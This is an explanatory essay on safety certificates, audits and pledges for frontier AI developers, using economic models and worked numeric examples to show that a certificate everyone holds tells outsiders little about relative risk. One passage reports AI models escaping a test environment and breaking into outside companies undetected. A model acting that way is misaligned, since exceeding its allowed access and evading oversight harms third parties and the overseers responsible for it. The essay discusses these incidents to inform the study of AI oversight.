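# When every AI developer holds the same safety certificate: what it tells outsiders about risk, and what would tell them more

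## What safety certificates are for, and which credentials frontier AI developers share

A safety certificate is a certifier's public statement that a developer, product or process met a stated standard. The certifier tests or audits, then decides who gets the certificate. Certificates are common where buyers cannot check safety themselves, and most people rely on them without noticing, as when they plug in a kettle or step into a lift. In 2026, legislators, the White House and several companies began to build something similar for frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

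If they succeed, the result may be universal certification, where every developer in the comparison holds the same certificate. Outsiders would then know that each developer had cleared the bar, the lowest measured level of safety that earns a pass. The certificate would not help them tell safer developers from riskier ones, although the need to pass might have led some developers to improve. As of December 2026, no single certificate covers every frontier AI developer, and most of the credentials they share are not certificates.

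### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Certificates exist because sellers know things that buyers do not. The economist George Akerlof described this problem of hidden quality in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose that half the cars on a lot are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000, and only the owners know which is which. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. An owner who values a sound car at $8,000 will not sell at that price, so the sound cars leave the lot. Buyers realize that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000. People who would have paid $9,000 for a sound car cannot get one. A report from a mechanic whom the buyer trusts can solve this problem, because it lets the owner of a sound car prove that it is not a lemon.

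For an AI developer, the hidden quality is its actual risk, meaning the probability and size of the harm that its systems and conduct would cause. Customers, insurers and governments cannot observe this directly. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, and that insurers have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic risk. Both advocate independent verification, but their main example is hard to dismiss. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone detecting it at the time. A certifier of AI developers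 would therefore have to discover some things that the developer itself does not know, whereas the car owner in Akerlof's example already knows about the gearbox.

Hidden effort, which economists call moral hazard, arises when one party can't see how carefully another does its work. Suppose a homeowner pays a builder to waterproof a cellar. Once the plaster is up, nobody can see whether the builder applied one coat of sealant or two, and in a year with little rain even a badly sealed cellar stays dry. The builder bears the cost of the second coat while the homeowner gets most of the benefit, so the builder is tempted to skip it. AI developers face a similar temptation to skimp on testing and security, where outsiders can't easily see how much care they take. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff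 raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face intrusion and that the company ignored them. Outsiders learned of this from company emails after the harm had occurred.

A mechanic can determine the condition of a gearbox in one visit. A developer's effort on safety is harder to certify, because it can change from one project to the next and the developer can adjust it with the inspection in mind. A certificate that reflects a developer's care in March is weak evidence of its care in September, when it may be rushing to release a new model.

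### Pledges, policies, audits, certificates and licences

A lift in an office block can illustrate the differences between a pledge, a published policy, an audit, a certificate and a licence. The owner makes a pledge by promising the tenants to keep the lift safe. A maintenance schedule pinned up by the owner is a published policy. Tenants can read it and complain about a missed service, but the owner wrote it and can change it. In an audit, someone other than the owner, such as an engineer, examines the lift and its records against a set of criteria and writes up the findings, which may run to fifty pages and go only to the owner. A certificate is a notice in the lift stating that it met a named standard on a given date. If the city forbids anyone to run a lift without its permission, that permission is a licence.

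A certifier can refuse a certificate, and an authority can refuse or withdraw a licence, but a company can make a pledge without anyone's approval. A quick way to test anything that looks like a certificate is to ask whether someone outside the company could have refused it, and under what published standard.

### What the developers hold in December 2026

The most prominent shared credential is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

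- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

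It also had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the resulting White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires the companies to publish what the auditors find. On New Year's Day, all six companies may be able to say truthfully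 that they have an external safety auditor, but this would show only that they had hired one.

The accord is therefore a pledge to undergo an audit. Its breadth is partly deliberate. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted it, described it to reporters as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". But it does not include two of the largest American developers or any Chinese developer.

The table compares it with three older credentials. For the EU code and the Seoul commitments, the table uses the first published lists of signatories, so it omits later signatures.

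| Developer | White House accord (September 2026) | Published safety framework | EU Code of Practice (August 2025 list) | Seoul commitments (May 2024 list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Declined | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
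| Nvidia | Signed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Attended, did not sign | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Attended, did not sign | Yes | Signed | Signed |

A safety framework describes how a developer will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. California has required large frontier developers to publish one since 1 January 2026, so nearly all companies of that size in the American market now hold this credential. Each developer picks its own thresholds, and outside reviewers have given the documents quite different grades.

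Many of these frameworks go back to the Seoul commitments, made at an AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable. The signatories came from an unusually wide range of countries and included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. The companies pledged to write a policy, and no certifier was involved.

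Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use it to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which gives a regulator more reason to check that they keep their promise. But they sign before anyone has examined their compliance, so the signature is also a pledge. Meta refused to sign, so from the start the code was not universal among the American developers.

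ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It offers a real certificate, because certification bodies audit applicants against the standard and can turn them down. Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024 that it had the certificate, and Anthropic did the same in January 2025. A table showing only which developers hold the certificate would mislead, because each certificate covers only the services that its holder put forward, and these may differ greatly between holders. The standard also deals with procedures, namely whether the organisation identifies its AI risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews the results. A company could meet all of these requirements while training a model with alarming capabilities. Even if every frontier developer obtained the certificate, they would all be certified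 for something not closely related to catastrophic risk.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a federal process, a little like licensing, for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary, so a developer may lawfully release a model without it. The framework behind the review was still not public on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. A pass is of little use to insurers or customers who cannot read the criteria.

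### Audits required by law, and the proposed verifiers

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the audit duty applies to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. California and New York use the same thresholds but require no audit. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that an audit is required every year.

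Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the copy.

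The main requirement is that the developer write a safety framework and follow it. Suppose one developer's framework blocks the release of any model that gives a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon, while a rival's blocks only models that could design a new pathogen unaided. If both developers follow their frameworks, both auditors can truthfully write that the developer substantially complied, although the rival's framework leaves far more room to release something dangerous. The audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do, which outsiders can't see for themselves, but it leaves the company to decide, for the most part, how strict its promises are.

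The result has nearly all the parts of a certificate (an outsider who can say no, a stated standard and a public finding), although the law does not call it one. It may also come closer to being universal than anything in the table. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the law as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. It is unclear whether Illinois could enforce the law against a company in Hangzhou. The state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even $3 million is only about 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the audit duty covers. A laboratory with enormous funding but few sales does not have to be audited, however risky its models are.

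Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to CNN coverage cited in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who took as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the authority, and it can expel them, so a new body that copied it closely would in practice issue licences. If membership were voluntary and the body only tested its members' models and announced which ones passed, it would issue certificates, and all its founders would presumably expect to get one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could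 become "a checkbox exercise" without agreed measurement standards and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 and that OpenAI supports. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so it is not yet binding. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

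The bill has two tiers, defined by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. The spending test would cover some well-funded laboratories that the Illinois law misses because they have few sales. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer itself would not need a licence to release a model.

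These verifiers would have a harder job than the Illinois auditors, because they would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate as well as whether the developer follows them. A verifier would report at least every six months, listing the deficiencies it found and recommending corrections. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then give a signed opinion on whether the response was good enough. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that. Verifiers would have a strong reason to record problems, because a verifier whose approved models turned out to fall short would lose its licence unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make.

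A favourable opinion from such a verifier would in effect be a safety certificate, and all of the largest American developers would need to seek one. Under the bill's unusual standard, risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer whose model is expected to bring large benefits could therefore carry more risk than a competitor and still pass. Each verifier would also propose its own benchmarks and methods for the department to approve, subject to minimum requirements, so two developers with the same favourable opinion might have passed different tests.

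## How much a pass tells you, and why it tells you nothing about differences when all pass

How much an insurer learns from a verifier's favourable opinion of a developer depends on how often the verifier would give a riskier developer the same opinion. The insurer learns a good deal if this would rarely happen, but if it would always happen, the opinion gives the insurer no grounds for charging one developer less than another. A small hypothetical industry is enough to illustrate this with numbers.

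Suppose six developers have annual chances of causing a severe incident of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8%. The average is 4%. Outsiders know these six figures but not which developer has which, so their best estimate for any one developer is 4%. A certifier measures all six without error and passes every developer whose chance is no higher than the bar. (Real certifiers also pass some developers by mistake, or because the developer gamed the test, and this weakens a pass further.)

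With the bar at 5%, the developers at 1, 2, 3 and 4% pass and the other two fail. The best estimate then drops to 2.5% for a developer that passed and rises to 7% for one that failed. With the bar at 10%, all six pass, and the best estimate for each is still 4%. Giving the certificate a grander name would not help. In the model in *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026), a certificate's name is irrelevant, and people who see the certificate respond to the average quality of those who hold it. If everyone holds it, that is the average quality of the whole market.

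### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1. For a developer that has passed:

odds of "safe" after the pass = odds of "safe" before the pass × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a safe developer passes, P(pass | safe), divided by the chance that an unsafe one does, P(pass | unsafe).

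Doctors use the same rule. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with a positive blood test for prostate cancer. The test is positive for 72% of men who have the cancer and 7% of men who do not, a likelihood ratio of about 10.3. Habibzadeh assumes that the man's chance of having cancer was 80% before the test, or odds of 4 to 1. The positive result raises the odds to about 41 to 1, or a 98% chance. If a broken machine gave every man a positive result, the ratio would be 1 and the doctor's estimate should stay at 80%. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a positive result with a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value, while one with an infinite ratio confirms the disease.

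A developer counts as safe here if its annual chance of a severe incident is 3% or less. Three of the six are safe, so the odds that a given developer is safe start at 1 to 1. With the bar at 5%, all three safe developers pass, and so does one of the three unsafe ones, the developer at 4%. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/3, or 3, so a pass raises the odds to 3 to 1. This matches a direct count, since three of the four developers that passed are safe. With the bar at 10%, all six pass, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. The stricter bar is more informative only because two of the unsafe developers fail it.

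A pass from a lenient certifier can still affect people's decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose how to investigate, but has to report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60 despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

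A certifier that wanted to pass as many developers as possible could use the prosecutor's strategy. If 30% of developers were safe, and customers would buy from any developer at least as likely to be safe as not, the certifier could pass all the safe developers and three in seven of the unsafe ones without losing the customers. If it passed everyone, customers would think each developer had only a 30% chance of being safe, and would buy from nobody. In general, beliefs after each possible result, weighted by how often that result occurs, must average out to the belief beforehand. When only one result is possible, the belief after it must equal the belief before it.

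### Bits and explained variance

A likelihood ratio describes a single result. Entropy, measured in bits, describes the certificate as a whole, by how uncertain its result is before anyone sees it. *MTC overview* (2012), an introduction to the mathematical theory of communication, uses playing cards as an example. Drawing a card at random from a normal deck generates log₂(52), or 5.7 bits. Drawing one from a deck of 52 kings of spades generates 0 bits, because everyone knew what the card would be. For a certificate that a share *p* of developers obtain, the formula is:

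entropy = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With the bar at 5%, *p* is two thirds and the entropy is 0.92 bits. A pass/fail result can carry at most 1 bit, when half of the developers pass. Matching each of the six developers to its risk would take far more, since even picking out one of them takes log₂(6), or 2.58 bits.

The entropy of the results is only an upper limit on what outsiders can learn from them about risk. If a certifier tossed a coin for each developer, each result would have an entropy of 1 bit, but outsiders would learn nothing about risk. The certifier in the example makes no errors, so outsiders get the full 0.92 bits. When every developer is sure to pass, the limit is zero, and more accurate measurement cannot raise it unless the certifier is prepared to report different results for different developers.

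Explained variance, unlike bits, takes account of how far apart the developers are, which matters a great deal to an insurer. The variance is the average squared distance of the six figures from their mean. Before certification, the squared distances add up to 34. With the bar at 5%, outsiders can measure each developer's distance from the mean of its own group, 2.5% or 7%, and the squared distances add up to 7. The result therefore explains 27 of the original 34, or about 79% of the variance.

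| Bar | Developers that pass | Mean risk of those that pass | Mean risk of those that fail | Variance explained | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1 of 6 | 1% | 4.6% | 32% | 0.65 bits |
| 2.5% | 2 of 6 | 1.5% | 5.25% | 55% | 0.92 bits |
| 3.5% | 3 of 6 | 2% | 6% | 71% | 1 bit |
| 5% | 4 of 6 | 2.5% | 7% | 79% | 0.92 bits |
| 7% | 5 of 6 | 3.2% | 8% | 56% | 0.65 bits |
| 10% | 6 of 6 | 4% | None fail | 0% | 0 bits |

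The bars at 2.5% and 5% have the same entropy, but the 5% bar explains much more of the variance because it separates the two riskiest developers from the rest. Between the last two rows, the share of variance explained falls from more than half, when the certifier refuses only the riskiest developer, to zero, when it refuses nobody.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, also measure information by squared error. In their simplest case, where quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the best single bar sits at the midpoint and removes three quarters of the error. The remaining quarter is the spread among those on the same side of the bar. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that a safety seal usually doesn't show whether a product passed narrowly or by a wide margin. The developers at 1% and 4% get the same certificate, although the second is four times as risky, and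 only a finer grade could separate them.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) say that variance and entropy are both legitimate measures of uncertainty because each matches the loss, in some decision, from not knowing the truth. For squared error, the information in a piece of news is the square of the change in the best estimate. A pass at the 5% bar moves the estimate from 4% to 2.5%, which scores 2.25, while a fail moves it to 7%, which scores 9. A fail is therefore four times as informative as a pass. The universal pass doesn't change the estimate, so it scores zero.

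A certificate's practical value depends on what the outsider has to decide. If there were no certificate, an insurer that accepts an expected risk of up to 3% would refuse all six developers, including the one whose risk is 1%. With the 5% bar, it would cover the four that passed. With the 10% bar, it would again refuse all six. An insurer that accepts up to 5% would cover all six without a certificate, and would use the 5% bar only to turn away the two that failed.

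These insurers might well disagree about where the bar should be, but neither could do better with the universal pass than with any other certificate in the table. This follows from the statistician David Blackwell's ordering of signals. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) explains that every decision maker does at least as well with one signal as with another exactly when someone could produce the second by scrambling the first. Anyone with the 5% results can produce the universal certificate by changing every "fail" to "pass", but nobody can recover the 5% results from six identical certificates.

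### A lenient bar or a safer industry

All six developers might pass because the certifier set the bar at 10%, which they all already met. The average risk would then stay at 4%, and the certificate would change neither what developers do nor what outsiders know. Certifiers often have commercial reasons to be this lenient.

But the certifier might instead keep the bar at 5%, and the developers at 6% and 8% might do enough safety work to come down to 5% and qualify. The six figures would then be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5%, averaging 3.3%. The expected number of severe incidents across the industry would fall from 0.24 to 0.20 a year, provided the other four developers did not relax once certified. This fall in risk is the floor effect. Differentiation, the ability of outsiders to tell lower-risk developers from higher-risk ones, would still be zero, because all six would hold the same certificate.

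Being unable to tell the developers apart does less damage after such an improvement. A customer who picks blindly now gets a developer at 5% at worst, down from 8%, and the variance among the six has fallen from 5.67 to 2.22. The best developer is still five times as safe as the worst, and the customer has no way to find it. But this loss of information doesn't mean the certificate has failed. The 5% bar was most informative while two developers were failing it, and most people would rather have the safer industry.

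Someone who sees only the six certificates cannot tell which of these things happened, and watching for a year would hardly help. If incidents at different developers are independent, the chance of a year with no severe incident is 78% in the unimproved industry and 82% in the improved one, so such a year favours the improved industry by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04. First-attempt results would show which one happened, since two developers would have failed at 5% before they passed, and none would have failed at 10%. Outsiders could also see which developers had to change something to pass if they could read the lists of deficiencies that verifiers would draw up under the FRONTIER Act.

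### What outsiders can still learn when everyone passes

The outsiders in the example knew the six figures in advance. Real insurers are also unsure about the industry as a whole, and a universal pass can change their minds about that. Suppose an insurer thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Either the six figures are the original ones, which average 4%, or the worst developer is instead at 20%, which raises the average to 6%. The insurer's estimate for any one developer is then 5%. If all six pass an accurate test with the bar at 10%, the insurer can rule out the second possibility, and its estimate for every developer falls to 4%. It could reasonably cut everyone's premium by the same amount. This is consistent with the constraint on beliefs, because a failure would have raised the insurer's average estimate.

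How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely the test was to catch the developer at 20%. If the chance was 90%, the likelihood ratio for a universal pass is 10 and the estimate falls to about 4.2%. If it was 50%, the ratio is 2 and the estimate falls only to about 4.7%. If the test would never have caught that developer, the estimate stays at 5%. The six certificates look the same in all three cases, so outsiders can't tell from them which one applies.

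The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this quality of a test severity. She writes in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) that a claim passes severely if the test would probably have found evidence against it, had it been false. She adds in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a claim has not passed a severe test if people did little or nothing that could have refuted it. Mayo treats being well tested and being probable as different goals, but both require asking here how likely an unsafe developer was to fail.

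It is hard to judge how much a pass is worth as evidence when nobody has failed. Past refusals to certify would be good evidence of how well the certifier detects problems, and so would a trial in which it had to find faults planted in a model. Without either, there is reason to doubt that a pass means much. For example, an auditor who relied on Anthropic's own list of incidents before the company discovered its models' three break-ins would have found nothing wrong, so a pass from that auditor would have been weak evidence that no break-ins had occurred.

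A certificate's popularity also doesn't show that it is informative. In the model of *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), firms can keep paying for noisy ratings and using them widely even when the ratings contain little information. With enough noise, buyers learn from a rating only that the firm chose to get one.

A nearly universal certificate can be most informative about a developer that lacks it. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2013) note in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* that where most sellers hold a badge, its absence could be a very bad sign. If a seventh developer took the test with the 10% bar and failed, outsiders would know that its risk was more than two and a half times the average of the other six. But a newcomer may not have applied yet, and in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model the certifier reports both failures and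 non-applicants as "uncertified". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, but neither failed a test, so not signing is weak evidence about their risk.

Buyers can still treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment with pairs of sellers. When sellers could show a certificate but neither did, buyers bought lower-quality goods less often than when no certificate was available. The effect disappeared for higher-quality goods, which buyers bought more than 90% of the time whatever the sellers showed. So the harm to an uncertified newcomer probably depends on how worried its customers already are.

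Withdrawals are informative for a similar reason. If a holder has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its certificate in a given year, a withdrawal carries 6.6 bits and another year without one carries about 0.01. It is less certain whether a withdrawal is bad news about safety. *The financial impact of a withdrawn ISO 9001 certificate* compared companies that had lost this quality management certificate with similar companies that had not, and found no significant difference in return on assets, return on sales or sales growth. These measures of business performance might not pick up a decline in quality or safety. A company may also give up a certificate because it no longer thinks it worth the fee, so an outsider needs to know the reason for a withdrawal. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule for reporting invalidated findings would help with this.

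## Why certifiers end up with a pass that almost everyone gets

If developers could prove their own risk at no cost, outsiders would hardly need a certifier. Suppose each of the six developers in the earlier example, with annual chances of a severe incident of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8%, can publish a figure that nobody can fake. If none of them publishes, customers assume the average of 4% for each, so the developer at 1% gains by publishing. The other five then average 4.6%, so the developer at 2% gains by publishing too. The average for those who haven't published rises to 5.25%, 6% and 7% as the developers at 2, 3 and 4% publish. Once the developer at 6% has published, everyone can work out the last figure.

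Economists call this process unravelling. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces the argument to Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and others around 1980, and also describes what stops unravelling. A cost of disclosure is enough to stop it. If publishing costs a developer as much as it would gain by looking 2.5 percentage points safer, the developers at 1 and 2% still publish. The developer at 3% would look only 2.25 points safer than those that don't publish, so it doesn't publish either, and customers can't tell it from the one at 8%.

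Unravelling also stops when customers can't tell which developers know their own risk. Suppose each of the six developers has an even chance of having measured its risk. On average, three have no figure to disclose, and their mean risk is 4%. If the developers at 6% and 8% hide their figures whenever they have them, they add one more silent developer on average, with a mean risk of 7%. Customers should then assume a risk of 4.75% for any silent developer. That is lower than 6% or 8%, so both developers benefit from hiding their figures. Frontier developers are in a similar position. Before Anthropic reviewed its records, it knew of no break-ins to disclose, and outsiders could not have told it apart from a developer that had found some and kept quiet.

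A certifier could fill both gaps by testing every developer and publishing the results. But certifiers decide what to publish, and they often benefit from publishing less than they know.

### Charging sellers not to look like the worst

In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri worked out that a profit-seeking certifier without competitors would reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

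Guerra (2001) works through the simplest case in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*. Sellers know their own quality, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and buyers will pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The certifier can measure quality for free. It sets one flat fee and commits in advance to what it will announce.

Suppose first that the certifier announces exact quality. A seller of quality *x* who pays the fee sells for *x*. If everyone below *x* stays uncertified, a seller who doesn't pay sells for *x*/2, the average quality of that group. The marginal seller is indifferent between the two, so *x* − fee = *x*/2, and *x* is twice the fee. The certifier earns the most by charging 1/4. The top half of sellers pay that fee, which brings in 1/8 per seller in the market.

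Suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every applicant except those of the lowest possible quality. If buyers expect all other sellers to hold it, a certified product sells for the average, 1/2, and an uncertified one sells for nothing, because buyers assume it is of the lowest quality. Every seller will then pay up to 1/2 for a certificate. The certifier charges 1/2, which takes all of the sellers' revenue and earns it four times as much as exact grades did. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, since they would have paid the same 1/2 without the certifier.

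In this example, the certificate carries no information, yet the gain from holding it (the certificate premium) is half the value of the best product in the market. A large premium is therefore poor evidence that a certificate is informative.

When some products do their buyers more harm than good, the certifier does have a reason to turn sellers away. If quality is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average product is worth nothing and nobody buys. A certifier that passes only products above 0 lets those sell for 1/2 and can take all of that as its fee. With a higher bar, it would lose more fee income from having fewer applicants than it would gain from the higher price. The certifier therefore screens out the harmful half of the products, which helps buyers, but it still passes products that are barely worth having.

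That point also depends on harm to the buyer, and the most serious risks from frontier AI fall mainly on other people. A model that saves a law firm thousands of hours but could also help a stranger build a weapon is well worth having for the firm. A certifier whose income depended on what customers would pay for might pass it comfortably.

Competition between certifiers can end the universal pass. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* finds that it can lead to full disclosure, and the example suggests why. A seller of quality 0.9 who pays 1/2 for the universal certificate and sells for 1/2 is left with nothing. If a second certifier offers to publish exact scores for a fee of 0.1, that seller can sell for 0.9 and keep 0.8. As the best sellers leave, the average quality of those still holding the universal certificate falls, and the next best have a reason to switch too.

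The flat fee also matters, because the certifier has to blur its results to get weak sellers to pay as much as strong ones. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that can charge more for a better result earns just as much while publishing everything. It could charge 0.9 for a certificate of quality 0.9 and 0.2 for a certificate of quality 0.2, and would again collect 1/2 on average. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit rating agencies, because an agency that earns more from a good rating is tempted to inflate it. This remedy is sensible, but it may lead even an honest certifier to issue a vaguer certificate.

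### Coarse grades that bring in more applicants

A certifier with no interest in profit may still prefer a pass to a score. Harbaugh and Rasmusen consider one that wants only to inform the public as well as possible and measures every applicant exactly. Certification is voluntary and applying takes time and effort, so a mediocre seller won't apply for a certificate that shows it to be mediocre.

Quality is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under exact grading, a seller of quality *x* is on the margin when *x* − *c* = *x*/2, so only sellers above 2*c* apply. The public knows the quality of those sellers perfectly, and knows only that the rest lie between 0 and 2*c*. The variance in quality among the rest is (2*c*)²/12. Since they make up a share 2*c* of the market, the average squared error across all sellers is 8*c*³/12.

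With a single bar at 1/2, passing raises the public's estimate from 1/4 to 3/4, so every seller above the bar will apply if *c* is at most 1/2. For any such cost, the error is 1/48, because each half of the market has a width of 1/2 and a variance of (1/2)²/12. The error under exact grades, 8*c*³/12, reaches 1/48 at *c* ≈ 0.315. Above that cost, the public learns more from pass/fail than from exact grades, because so few sellers apply for exact grades.

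Harbaugh and Rasmusen confirm both formulas, but find that "honors" grading, in which the best sellers get exact scores and middling ones get a plain pass, does better in this case than either pass/fail or exact grading. Here, sellers below *c* would fail, those between *c* and 2*c* would pass, and those above 2*c* would get an exact score. A plain pass raises the estimate from *c*/2 to 3*c*/2, a gain that just covers the cost of applying. Sellers within each of the two lower groups, both of width *c*, still can't be told apart, and the error is *c*³/6, a quarter of what exact grading leaves. The table gives the errors as shares of the variance that existed before anyone was certified.

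| Application cost *c* | Who applies for an exact grade | Left unexplained by exact grades | Left unexplained by pass/fail | Left unexplained by honours grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Quality above 0.2 | 0.8% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | Quality above 0.4 | 6.4% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | Quality above 0.6 | 21.6% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 0.4 | Quality above 0.8 | 51.2% | 25% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | Nobody | 100% | 25% | 25% |

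A bare pass beats exact grades only when applying is very expensive. A cost of 0.315 is nearly a third of the difference in value between the best product in the market and a worthless one.

In other markets, pass/fail is the most informative scheme. If sellers become steadily rarer towards the top of the scale, this is true once *c* exceeds about 0.41. If they become steadily more common towards the top, exact grading attracts nobody once *c* passes 1/3, while a pass/fail scheme can still work at costs of nearly 2/3. But to attract applicants at such costs, the certifier has to set the bar close to zero. Sellers will bear the cost only if failing looks terrible, and it looks worst when only the very worst sellers fail. So where most sellers are good and certification costs are high, even a certifier whose aim is to inform the public will pass almost everyone.

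### Sellers who can hide a bad result

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, sellers know their own quality before they apply. Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who must pay a certifier to learn their quality and can hide a bad result. They conclude that a monopoly certifier would choose to certify only some sellers.

A market for old paintings shows how this works. Each painting is equally likely to be a master's work (worth $10,000 to buyers), a pupil's work ($6,000) or a copy ($2,000), and nobody can tell which without a laboratory test. Keeping an untested painting is worth $4,000 to its owner on average. The laboratory does best by reporting exactly who painted each picture and charging about $2,670, a price at which three quarters of owners buy the test. Owners who learn they have a copy hide the report and sell the picture as untested. Half the pictures sold as untested are therefore copies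 with hidden reports and half were never tested, so they sell for $4,000.

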